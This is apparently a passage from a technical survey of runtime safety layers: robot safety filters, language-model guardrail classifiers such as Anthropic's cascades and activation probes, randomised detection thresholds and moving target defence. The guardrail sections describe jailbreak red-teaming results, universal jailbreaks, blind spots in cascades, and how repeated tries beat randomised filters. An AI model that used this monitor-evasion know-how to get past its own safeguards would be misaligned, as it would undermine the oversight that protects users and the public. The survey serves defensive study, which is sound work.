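*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) removes the need for a single fixed manoeuvre. Its filter predicts the state the requested command would lead to, then samples hundreds of command sequences from there. If at least one is safe, the filter passes the request and stores the best sequence. If none is safe, it rejects the request and sends the next command from the sequence it stored earlier, so it never has to find an escape after the danger has arisen.

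Safety depends on every stored sequence ending in a state where the machine can stay. If that state is a standstill, the planning horizon must be longer than the stopping time, which is 5 seconds for the example car at 20 m/s. The filter also needs an accurate model and must start from a state where it has found a safe sequence.

The probabilistic guarantee concerns needless interventions. The number of samples N must satisfy

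N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + 1)

If the filter intervenes, the chance that one more sampled action sequence would have been safe is at most ε, with confidence 1 − β. In the tests, ε was 0.1 and β was 10⁻¹⁶, which required 757 samples. The guarantee depends on how often the sampler generates each sequence, so the filter may miss a safe sequence that the sampler rarely proposes. A version with a less varied sampler left a simulated robot stuck among obstacles.

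Park and colleagues also simulated a junction without traffic lights, using 100 test cases for each number of vehicles. On its own, a learned controller caused collisions in 4 cases with three vehicles, 12 with four and 15 with five. With the filter, there were no collisions, but the filter intervened in 8, 21 and 38 cases respectively. At least 23 of the 38 five-vehicle cases would therefore have ended without a collision anyway.

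### Computing the whole safe set

Reachability analysis calculates the largest safe set instead of relying on a chosen backup. It can also account for the worst disturbance within stated limits, such as wind from the most dangerous direction. For the car, it would recover the stopping-distance boundary without the designer supplying a formula.

Like GUARDIAN, the usual method relies on a grid of states, so it suits only systems with few variables. In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) solved a four-variable problem with 31 grid points per variable, nearly a million cells, in 16 milliseconds on a workstation graphics processor. That is fast enough to recompute the safe set while a robot moves, which helps when obstacles or winds change. With eight variables, the same spacing would need about 850 billion cells, and a humanoid has far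 more than eight variables.

Neural networks can approximate the answer for larger systems. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng and Sahin (2026) report accurate results on test problems with up to 80 dimensions and describe using a learned filter on a small physical car. However, Weekly and Bayen point out that learned approximations are harder to certify than grid solutions, so the guarantee is weaker.

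### Checking sequences of tasks

An operator can also prevent some of these failures before the filter has to act. Bao and colleagues suggest forbidding users from inserting tasks into a schedule the robot has already accepted. An attacker would then have to guess future tasks, but the robot would be less flexible and might make more journeys.

A less restrictive scheduler could simulate the whole revised sequence before accepting a request, starting each task from the posture the previous task would leave the robot in. Testing every task from the same starting posture would miss the failures that Bao and colleagues found. The scheduler would need an accurate map and would have to rerun the simulation when people or furniture moved. Designers can write rules about permitted sequences in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always, eventually or never happen. According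 to Wang and colleagues, proving that a machine will follow such rules is an active area of research.

An emergency stop is a weaker safeguard for a humanoid than for a car, because a humanoid that stops suddenly may fall, and one that moves to a fixed recovery posture may hit someone on the way. Bao and colleagues therefore recommend a stop procedure that adapts to the robot's situation.

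## Screening requests and answers with guardrail classifiers

A guardrail classifier has to learn from examples which texts would help someone cause harm, because no equation predicts this. A robot's safety filter, by contrast, can use a model of the machine to calculate whether a safe command will still be available. The classifier's success also depends partly on which part of the conversation it is given.

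### Where the classifier sits

A request classifier runs before the model writes anything, so it can block a plainly harmful question with little compute and without showing the user any part of an answer. But because it scores the request without seeing the answer, it will miss requests that look harmless but lead to harmful answers, and block alarming questions that would have led only to sensible safety advice.

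A classifier on the answer checks the text the user would receive. Most services display an answer token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) as the language model produces it, so the classifier has to score unfinished text. Waiting for more text gives it more evidence, but by then the user may already have read something harmful. Some answers are also hard to judge without the question.

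An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the request. This removes the ambiguity of reading one without the other but takes more computation. It can still miss a harmful project spread over many separate conversations, which only monitoring across requests could catch.

A classifier that acts while the model is writing can stop only the part of the answer that hasn't been written yet. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) count an attack as blocked if the classifier flags it at any point in the answer, and they acknowledge that this may understate the attackers' success.

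### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system in which one classifier screens requests and another screens answers. The "constitution" is a written list of the kinds of content the system allows and forbids. It might allow chemistry homework but forbid instructions for making chemical weapons. Anthropic used its model Claude to write many requests and answers of each kind, translated them into other languages, and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. To reduce false alarms, it added harmless requests written by a contractor, then trained the classifiers on the whole collection. If a new kind of attack appears, the company can amend the constitution and generate new examples.

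Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attacks that the model's own training would have let through. They also increased the computing power needed by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals amounts to 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 and was not statistically significant.

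At a success rate of 4.4%, about 440 of 10,000 prompts still succeed, and an attacker can reuse them. Anthropic also offered people money to red-team the system, meaning to try to break it. In the first test, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype and found no universal jailbreak. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

A week-long public demonstration in February 2025 went less well. Nobody got answers to all eight forbidden questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. By then, the 339 participants who had passed at least one question had spent about 3,700 hours on the task.

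The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal operation it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weaknesses.

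### Reading the request and the answer together

Further testing showed that the two separate classifiers missed harm that was visible only when the request and answer were read together. Attacks that exploited this gap also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues are not much reassured by this, because the loss varied so much between attacks that a new one might weaken the model far less.

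The researchers replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It scores the request first, then scores the request and the answer so far together every few tokens. The service stores its computation on the earlier text instead of repeating it. The exchange classifier needed no special training, because the researchers reused their request classifier and gave it the whole exchange. Running it took about 50% more compute than running the old pair, because the old answer classifier was a smaller model.

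### A cheap first stage

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade. A small classifier screens every exchange, and a larger, more accurate one checks only the exchanges that the small one flags. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because a flag triggers a second check rather than a refusal.

A cascade has a weakness of its own, which is that the second stage never sees a harmful exchange that the first stage passes. If the first stage misses a share m₁ of harmful exchanges, and the second misses a share m₂ of those it receives, then

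overall miss rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁) · m₂

If the first stage misses 2% of attacks (m₁) and the second misses 10% of those it receives (m₂), the cascade misses 11.8%. Improving the second stage cannot bring this below 2%. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold, and the researchers chose one that flagged the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests. This threshold sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

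The new system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Only part of this saving came from the cascade, because switching to an updated second-stage model had already cut compute threefold. The first stage still ran on everything and now accounted for about 77% of the total, so the next saving had to come from that stage.

### Probes on the model's internal activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. The model needs these numbers to write its answer, so a classifier that uses them gets most of its computation free. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

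z = w · a + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here a is the list of activations at the current token, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The second line turns z into a score between 0 and 1. For example, a z of 0 gives 0.5 and a z of 3 gives 0.95. The researchers estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

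Training such a probe is awkward because the labels describe whole exchanges, whereas the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 0.5, because half of the examples containing it carry the label "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's contribution to the training error:

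weight of token t = e^(z_t) / (sum of e^z over all tokens)

If z is −4, −3 and 2 at three tokens, their weights are 0.2%, 0.7% and 99.1%, so training concentrates on the token that looks harmful and leaves the harmless opening almost alone. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm, as it should, because one flag is enough to stop an answer. The researchers also average z over 16 tokens so that a single odd token cannot trigger a flag. Each change lowered the attackers' success rate, and combining them lowered it most.

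The probe was tested on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not used in training. Each classifier's threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe. It did better than the small classifier from the cascade and almost as well as the large one. But it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, and scientists are the users most likely to make requests near the boundary.

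Averaging the probe's z with the large classifier's worked better than using either alone. The two tended to make different mistakes, more so than a pair of external classifiers did. The researchers chose the best mixing weights on the same exchanges they used to report the result, which makes it look somewhat better than it is. Equal weights did nearly as well.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal activations. This is plausible, but the recorded attacks cannot establish it because the attackers had not designed them to get past a probe.

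The final system combines these parts. A probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a larger external classifier scores the exchange too, and the decision depends on

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

For example, a z of 3 from the probe and −1 from the classifier combine to give 1.2, so a strong signal from one can outweigh a mildly negative score from the other. The probe is the only check on exchanges it does not escalate.

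On real traffic, the probe escalated about 55,000 of every million exchanges (5.5%). The system flagged 500 of them, so the second check cleared more than 99% of what it received. The whole system used about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

### What the red-teamers found

For each system, Anthropic gave red-teamers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and offered rewards of up to $25,000 or $35,000. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to at least six of the questions and each of those answers scored at least half as high for detail as the answer from a model without safeguards.

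| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The last column shows exact Poisson intervals, which are standard for rare events and treat each discovery as independent. All four intervals overlap. The exchange classifier appears to have halved the rate, but a result at least this good would occur about one time in four even if it were no harder to break than the old pair. That chance is about one in nine for the cascade and one in seven for the final system.

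Pooling the three newer systems gives stronger evidence, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. Chance alone would produce a split this favourable about one time in 22. Reading the whole exchange therefore probably helps, but too few vulnerabilities were found to estimate by how much or to rank the newer systems.

The intervals are too narrow because one skilled person can find several related vulnerabilities, so the discoveries are not independent. The conditions also changed between tests. The old classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the cascade guarded Opus 4, and the final system guarded Sonnet 4.5. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers the earlier questions with their marking schemes, and raised the top reward. The extra help and money should have made the attackers more effective, so the comparison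 may understate the improvement.

The results for universal jailbreaks were similar. Red-teamers found four attacks that got the old classifiers' system to answer all eight questions, after a self-reported average of 27 hours' work. They found one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none against the cascade. However, a footnote in the paper reports that experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. Finding no universal jailbreak in a reward programme is therefore weak evidence about what better-equipped attackers could do.

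The same caution applies to the final system. In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. But they made 198,000 attempts, fewer than a third of the 660,000 queries in AISI's attack on Anthropic's classifiers.

Cunningham and colleagues also found during development that bugs in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks. Even a perfect classifier can't screen exchanges that bypass it because of a faulty connection, so the defender has to test the complete service as well as the classifier.

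### Flags per million exchanges

The refusal rate fell from 0.38% in the original system to 0.05%, or from 3,800 to 500 exchanges per million. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop, but most of it came before the new design. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old pair of classifiers for their comparison, the pair refused only 0.073% of production traffic.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the rebuilt pair | Refusals per million |
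|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt request and answer classifiers | 100% | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 380 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 360 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 500 |

The final system refuses about a third fewer exchanges than the rebuilt pair, but more than the cascade. The switch to a probe therefore saved a great deal of computation but added some refusals. This may well be a good tradeoff for a company with enormous traffic, since a classifier that needs less computation can run on every conversation.

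These counts also include harmful requests that the systems correctly refused. Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, whereas the paper gives it as a share of all production queries. There are therefore at most 500 false alarms per million queries.

### What current system cards report

A system card is a developer's description of a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model released in two forms with different safeguards. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Probes have spread to cybersecurity. According to *Section 3*, an outside summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used probe classifiers to monitor for cyber misuse and limited access to vetted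 partners.

Fable's safeguards have intervened far more often than expected from the research figures. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early estimate that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to a less capable model. Up to 5% of sessions, or 50,000 in a million, may therefore have involved a switch. This is not directly comparable with 500 exchanges in a million, because a session can contain many exchanges and Fable's safeguards cover more subjects. Where the boundary is set probably also explains much of the difference, since IT Brief New Zealand reports that Fable 5 has a wider safety margin than earlier models.

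Moving the boundary can change the number of false alarms more than redesigning the classifier can. After Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026, biology-related switches fell by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. To judge how much the update reduced safety, a reader would also need the miss rate before and after it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a cascade whose first stage checks whether each conversation is about biology and chemistry or about cybersecurity, whereas Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of an attack. A second model, trained to reason about OpenAI's safety rules, then decides whether to block the answer. Topics are probably easier to recognise than disguised harm, but checking for them sends many ordinary conversations with biologists and programmers to the second stage, which takes more compute.

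For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's activations. If they detect a suspicious pattern, the system pauses the user's response while a separate check decides whether to resume or block it. This limits how much harmful text can reach the user before a decision. OpenAI has to retrain these classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ between models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the extra checks can also slow, pause or stop legitimate work.

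The GPT-6 Astra card includes results from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested the model together with its safeguards:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, of requests it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Allowed, of harmless requests | 99% | 95.3% |

The share of harmful requests that got through fell from 33.8% to 17.1%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 4.7%. These figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the classifiers contributed. The test also counted answers without real substance as refusals.

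In an early result for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that its safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that red-teamers wrote while attempting a set of tasks related to new biological threats. For GPT-6 Astra, four private testing companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, even though they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. OpenAI's own testers, who could also read the model's reasoning and the internal safety policies, found new jailbreaks that produced help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI then added countermeasures.

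Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without additional protection, and sets out how to detect when a model reaches them. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four main areas of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine learning research and harmful manipulation. An ability level can determine when a model needs a classifier, but it doesn't measure how well the classifier works.

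Testing a finished product can miss the failure of one of its layers. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of the model, which OpenAI released in November 2026, with its biology classifiers on and off. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening, but every version with the full production safeguards refused them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all the requests in that test.

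If SecureBio had tested only the complete product, the early version would have looked safe, even though almost nothing would have stopped those requests once an attacker got past the classifiers. OpenAI trains its classifiers separately from the model's own refusals to make the two less likely to fail on the same request. A defender can find out whether they do fail together only by testing each layer alone.

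## Randomising the filter or its threshold

An attacker who knows exactly where a layer's boundary lies can prepare an input that just passes it. If the defender randomises part of the layer, the attacker cannot be sure that the input will pass. Only the current setting has to stay secret, so the attacker may know every possible setting and how often the defender uses each one, as Kerckhoffs's principle advises the defender to assume.

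Defenders can randomise several different things, each with its own cost.

| What the defender randomises | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold | An anomaly detector that is stricter on some days than on others | More false alarms on the strict days |
| The choice of filter | Two classifiers with different weak points, only one of which screens each input | Building and maintaining both |
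| The input | Random noise added to an image before classification | More mistakes on ordinary images |
| The protected system | Small changes to the electrical properties of power lines | Disturbance to the system itself |

If the defender draws a new setting for every input, an attacker can resend a blocked input in the hope that the next setting lets it through. Drawing once per period, such as a day, makes repeats within that period useless but gives the attacker that long to learn the current setting.

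A safety filter can be randomised less than a detector, because every possible setting has to be safe by itself. If a tank overflows at 105, the defender could draw the filter's limit at random between 96 and 100, but not between 96 and 110. The guaranteed margin is still only 5, the same as with a fixed limit of 100, because a patient attacker will eventually meet the loosest setting.

### A game over the alarm threshold

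*A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021) studies a defender who draws one alarm threshold per period. The attacker falsifies sensor readings and gains nothing if the alarm goes off. The attacker knows the plant, the controller, the detector, the possible thresholds and the defender's costs, but not the current draw. The threshold does not affect how the plant runs, so the attacker cannot work it out from the measurements.

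Suppose the defender has two thresholds. In each period, false alarms cause a loss of 4 under the tight threshold and 1 under the loose one. The attacker can choose a small or a large attack. The small attack escapes both thresholds and does damage of 2. The large attack does damage of 9 under the loose threshold but none under the tight one, which catches it.

If the threshold is always tight, the attacker chooses the small attack and the defender's total cost is 4 + 2 = 6. If it is always loose, the attacker chooses the large attack and the cost is 1 + 9 = 10. If the defender chooses the tight threshold with probability p, the large attack does average damage of 9 · (1 − p). The defender needs p to be just high enough that the large attack is worth no more than the small one:

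9 · (1 − p) = 2, so p = 7/9

The average loss from false alarms is then 4 · 7/9 + 1 · 2/9 = 3.33. Either attack does damage of 2, so the total loss is 5.33.

| Periods with the tight threshold | Cost of false alarms | Damage from the small attack | Damage from the large attack | Total cost if the attacker chooses the more harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 90% | 3.7 | 2 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
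| 78% (7/9) | 3.33 | 2 | 2 | 5.33 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 7 |
| 0% | 1 | 2 | 9 | 10 |

Randomising reduces the defender's loss only by reducing false alarms. The attacker does as much damage as under a permanently tight threshold, but the defender can use the loose one in two periods out of nine. The attacker cannot do better even by knowing that the threshold is tight with probability 7/9. The probabilities have to be right, however, because choosing each threshold half the time would give a loss of 7, which is worse than never randomising.

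Randomising is also worthwhile only if attacks are common enough. If an attack came in only one period in five, the random mix would cost 3.33 + 0.2 · 2 = 3.73 per period, while a permanently loose threshold would cost 1 + 0.2 · 9 = 2.8. In this example, the mix is worthwhile only if attacks come in at least a third of all periods. Many plants are attacked far less often, so randomising makes sense for them only if the possible damage is very large compared with the cost of false alarms.

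A real defender rarely knows what the attacker wants. Umsonst and colleagues therefore let the defender assign a probability to each possible aim, and to there being no attacker, and suggest taking these probabilities from a risk assessment. They tested the method on a simulated process with four connected water tanks, where the defender could choose among six thresholds. Each time step was half a second. On average, the tightest threshold gave a false alarm every 10 steps (five seconds) and the loosest every million steps (nearly six days).

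When attacks on each of the four tanks were equally likely, the defender's best strategy never used the two tightest thresholds and used the loosest threshold 50% of the time. When the more damaging attacks became much more likely, it used the second-tightest threshold a third of the time. In a version where the attacker had a single known aim, the attacker's best reply was one of the two smallest worthwhile attacks 96% of the time. The random threshold therefore limited the damage mainly by making large attacks too risky.

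The result assumes that the whole attack fits within one period and that the attacker loses everything if an alarm is raised. Umsonst and colleagues admit that the second assumption mostly favours the defender. It is reasonable for an intruder who has spent months getting into a power company's network and would lose that access, provided staff respond to the alarm before any harm is done. It poorly describes a chatbot user who can try again after a refusal.

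### Why two classifiers can be better than one

The same reasoning applies to a choice between classifiers, because an input that fools one may not fool another. *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves that for any fixed classifier, some random mix of two classifiers has a lower average error under the worst attack. The proof assumes an attacker who can change each input by a small, limited amount, knows both classifiers and how often the defender uses each, and incurs a small penalty for making changes.

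The defender starts with one classifier, works out the best attack on it, and trains a second classifier to do as well as possible against that attack. For each input, the defender picks one of the two at random, using the original more than half the time. The second classifier has its own weak points, so the attacker has more attacks to choose from, but many of them work only part of the time.

Pinot and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing in which the best attack fools an ordinary classifier on 8 points. Retraining the classifier against the attack protects 5 of these points but exposes 4 others, leaving 7 vulnerable. With an even mix of two classifiers, 2 of the original attacks always work, while the other 6 and 3 new ones work half the time. On average, 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5 attacks succeed.

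They also show that retraining alone is never enough. Under their assumptions, once a defender has adapted a fixed classifier to the best attack, a different attack becomes the best one. No fixed classifier can therefore be the best possible defence against every attack.

One test compared a random mix of classifiers with a single classifier trained on attacked images, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Under a strong attack, the mix classified 55% of images correctly and the single classifier 42%. On unaltered images, the mix did slightly worse, with 80% against 83%. The attack took the exact weights of the mix into account, so the mix's advantage did not come from the attacker ignoring the randomness.

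The proof shows that a better mix exists, but not how much better it is. It also covers only attackers who do not randomise, though an attacker who knows the weights of the mix gains nothing on average by also choosing at random. More seriously, the 55% figure holds only for the attack in the test. Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that their method guarantees no level of accuracy and that stronger attacks have usually been found in the past.

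Adding noise to the input can provide such a guarantee. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, consider a defender who adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input. If the attacker changes the input by a total distance of at most a, then

increase in the error rate ≤ 2 · Φ(a / 2σ) − 1

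where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If a is half of σ, the attack can raise the error rate by at most 20 percentage points. If a equals σ, the limit is 38 points, and if a is twice σ, it is 68. More noise makes the guarantee stronger but also makes ordinary images harder to recognise. On CIFAR-10, the method gave accuracy above 82% on unaltered images and guaranteed 45% against changes of size 0.5.

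Randomness has also helped protect simpler filters. Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, randomised both the training and later use of a classifier. This made a random forest, which combines many decision trees, harder to evade on intrusion detection and spam data.

*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier work that used several classifiers, each relying on a different part of the available evidence. Choosing among them with equal probability gave the best protection against an active attacker. Placing the boundary at random also made evasion harder, but it reduced accuracy when there was no attack.

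Sethi and colleagues nevertheless argue that randomised classifiers reveal too much to an attacker who probes them, and that the attacker can then produce inputs that look just like legitimate ones. The defender would find such attacks hard to notice and hard to recover from. Sethi and colleagues recommend keeping some of the useful evidence out of the classifier, so that an attacker who has learned to pass it does not know everything that distinguishes legitimate inputs.

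### What a persistent attacker gains

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) object in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that a randomised classifier gives the attacker a new chance with every try. They call this the nag factor, after children who keep asking until their parents give in. If a classifier handles a particular input correctly with probability p, and each try is an independent draw, it handles all N tries correctly with probability p^N. A fixed classifier gives the same answer every time, so repeating an input doesn't help the attacker.

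One experiment tested randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. One version drew new noise for every request, while the other always used the same noise. As the attacker repeated the same image, the first version's accuracy fell below the second's. This happened even with 100 copies per vote, the number the method's inventors used.

Lucas and colleagues then tested whether the randomness had made these defences strong. For randomised smoothing and one other defence, the version with fixed noise was about as robust as the original. They conclude that the strength came from other parts of the design, such as the vote over many copies.

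A third defence, DiffPure, fits this conclusion less well. It adds noise to an image, then uses an image-generating model to remove both the noise and any changes the attacker has made. Its accuracy under attack fell from 88% with fresh noise to 67% with fixed noise, a large drop for a change that should make no difference. But alternating between only two noise patterns raised accuracy back to 83%, and three patterns did as well as fresh noise, so a little variation may provide most of the benefit.

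Attackers can also average out the randomness. Lucas and colleagues describe a defence that applied random changes to images and resisted the attacks of its time, until researchers designed an attack that took those changes into account. Sethi and colleagues mention a classifier that deliberately gives the wrong answer one time in five. If an attacker sent it the same request five times, the most common answer would match its real decision 94% of the time. The attacker would need about five times as many requests to learn the boundary, but the classifier would also pass one in five of the harmful inputs it had recognised and block one in five of the harmless ones.

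The two sides disagree partly because they measure different things. Pinot and colleagues measure the average success rate of a single attempt, whereas Lucas and colleagues measure whether any attempt succeeds. The right measure depends on whether the attacker needs to succeed only once or cannot afford to fail even once. In the table, all draws are independent, the filter blocks 90% of tries in the first case, and the attacker escapes notice in 90% of periods in the second.

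| Tries or periods | Chance that at least one try gets through | Chance that the attacker escapes notice every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 5 | 41% | 59% |
| 10 | 65% | 35% |
| 20 | 88% | 12% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 0.5% |

An attacker who wants one harmful answer from a chatbot needs to succeed only once, and nobody can take the answer back. If a filter blocks each try with 99% probability, the attacker has about an even chance of succeeding within 69 tries. By contrast, an intruder who has to falsify a plant's measurements for weeks without raising an alarm is more likely to be caught the longer the attack lasts.

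Independence is a strong assumption, because the retry arithmetic applies only to inputs on which the possible settings disagree. Suppose every classifier in a mix blocks the same nine out of ten of an attacker's inputs. The mix blocks 90% of the inputs, but retrying those nine would never help the attacker, and the tenth would pass every time, even if the defender chose a classifier at random.

Drawing a random setting once per period slows retries. If the setting changes daily, the attacker gets one useful try per day with a given input, so ten independent tries take ten days. A longer period slows retries further but gives the attacker more time to learn the setting, so the defender has to estimate how quickly an attacker could learn it and change it sooner.

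An attacker who knows the fixed noise can prepare an input for it, and the mathematical guarantee of randomised smoothing then no longer holds. In the experiments, however, the attacker gained almost nothing from knowing the noise once the vote included at least five noisy copies of the input. Lucas and colleagues leave open how much keeping the fixed noise secret would help. They also accept that randomness has worked against attackers who see only a classifier's outputs, as is usual for a chatbot user.

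### Changing the power grid itself

False readings pass a grid's bad-data check only if they fit the electrical properties of the lines, and moving target defence changes those properties. Some lines carry devices that can change their reactance, which affects how power divides between routes. If the operator changes the reactance of several lines, false readings that an attacker prepared for the old values no longer fit, and the check may raise an alarm.

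The operator has to choose which lines to change and by how much. Most methods calculate a single best plan for each level of demand, so similar days get similar plans, and an attacker who records measurements can gradually learn them. In *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (October 2026), Xiao and Weng instead trained a generative model to propose five different plans for each situation, so the operator can choose one of the workable plans at random.

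They tested this on a simulated grid with 118 buses and adjustable devices on about a fifth of its lines. With the new plans, the check detected 98.5% of attacks that used false readings prepared for the old reactances. It detected 95.7% with an established method that calculates one best plan. The false alarm rate was 5% for both.

In the harder test, the attacker kept collecting measurements while the defence was running. Detection fell as the attacker gathered more data, and it fell fastest with the established method. Always using the highest-rated of the five proposals slowed the decline. Choosing among the five at random kept detection substantially higher, and this advantage remained when the attacker had a lot of data.

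This is good evidence that variety helps, but randomness only slowed the attacker's learning. With only five plans, an attacker might also eventually recognise each one. Xiao and Weng leave the study of attackers who learn recurring plans to future work. The number of plans could matter more than how randomly the operator chooses among them.

Changing the grid raises the cost of generation, because power may no longer take the cheapest routes. In the simulation, the new plans added about $1,700 an hour, compared with $5,300 for the established method. The operator also has to check each plan before using it, since the power-flow calculation found no workable solution for about 6% of the plans that the model generated.

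The devices are also used for other tasks, such as steering power away from congested lines, so some may be unavailable. When about 20% of them were unavailable, at least one of the five proposed plans was usable in about 80% of situations, compared with about 25% for the established method's single plan. Having several plans ready is therefore useful even if the attacker never learns any of them.

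Xiao and Weng cite earlier analysis suggesting that hourly changes may be frequent enough, given the time an attacker needs to learn the new settings. More frequent changes would wear out the devices faster. A random alarm threshold leaves the grid as it is, so it avoids these drawbacks but cannot make old false readings conflict with one another.

### When the defence disturbs the plant

In factories and water plants, moving target defence often changes network addresses instead of physical equipment, so an intruder who has mapped the network has to find the controllers again. But a badly timed change can delay or lose a command on its way to a valve or pump. Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues (2026) warn in *BALLAST* that some earlier schemes may disrupt a plant more than the attacks they are meant to prevent.

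They tested the danger in a simulation based on SWaT, a water treatment testbed, with 50 half-hour runs for each method. They counted a safety violation when a tank level or the water's acidity stayed outside its permitted range for at least two consecutive readings, taken one second apart.

| Method | Lost network packets | Safety violations in 50 runs | Share of the intruder's probes that reached a live address |
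|---|---|---|---|
| No address changes | 0% | 0 | 99.5% |
| New addresses every 60 seconds, whatever the plant is doing | 12.3% | 16 | 35.2% |
| An earlier learning-based method | 5.9% | 5 | 12.4% |
| BALLAST | 0.08% | 0 | 14.8% |

The careless defence caused 16 violations in a plant that had none without it. The simulation did not compare this harm with the harm from an actual attack, so it does not show which is worse. But a plant operator would bear the harm from the defence every day, even if no one attacked.

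Losing a command hardly changes the process when the plant is steady, but if a valve is moving at the time, the valve can stay in the wrong position for a full control cycle, which lasts half a second in this plant.

Before each address change, BALLAST therefore predicts how the change would affect the tank levels and acidity over the next ten seconds, using a digital twin, a model trained on the plant's past data. If a predicted value is too close to a limit, the system keeps the old addresses for another interval. In effect, this is a runtime safety layer that checks the defender's own actions. When the system does change addresses, it keeps the old ones working briefly so that messages already sent can arrive.

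BALLAST also randomises the time between changes, usually to between two and a little over three minutes, to keep attackers from knowing when to look. In a separate test, an attacker who used machine learning to predict the next address succeeded 45.2% of the time against a predictable scheme and 8.3% of the time against the randomised one. Guessing would have succeeded 3.1% of the time.

The safety check made the defence slightly weaker, since it sometimes blocked a change that would have hindered the intruder. An intruder needed about 296 seconds to map a network defended by BALLAST, compared with 311 seconds under the earlier learning-based method and 12 seconds if the network never changed. Avoiding safety violations seems clearly worth the loss of 15 seconds.

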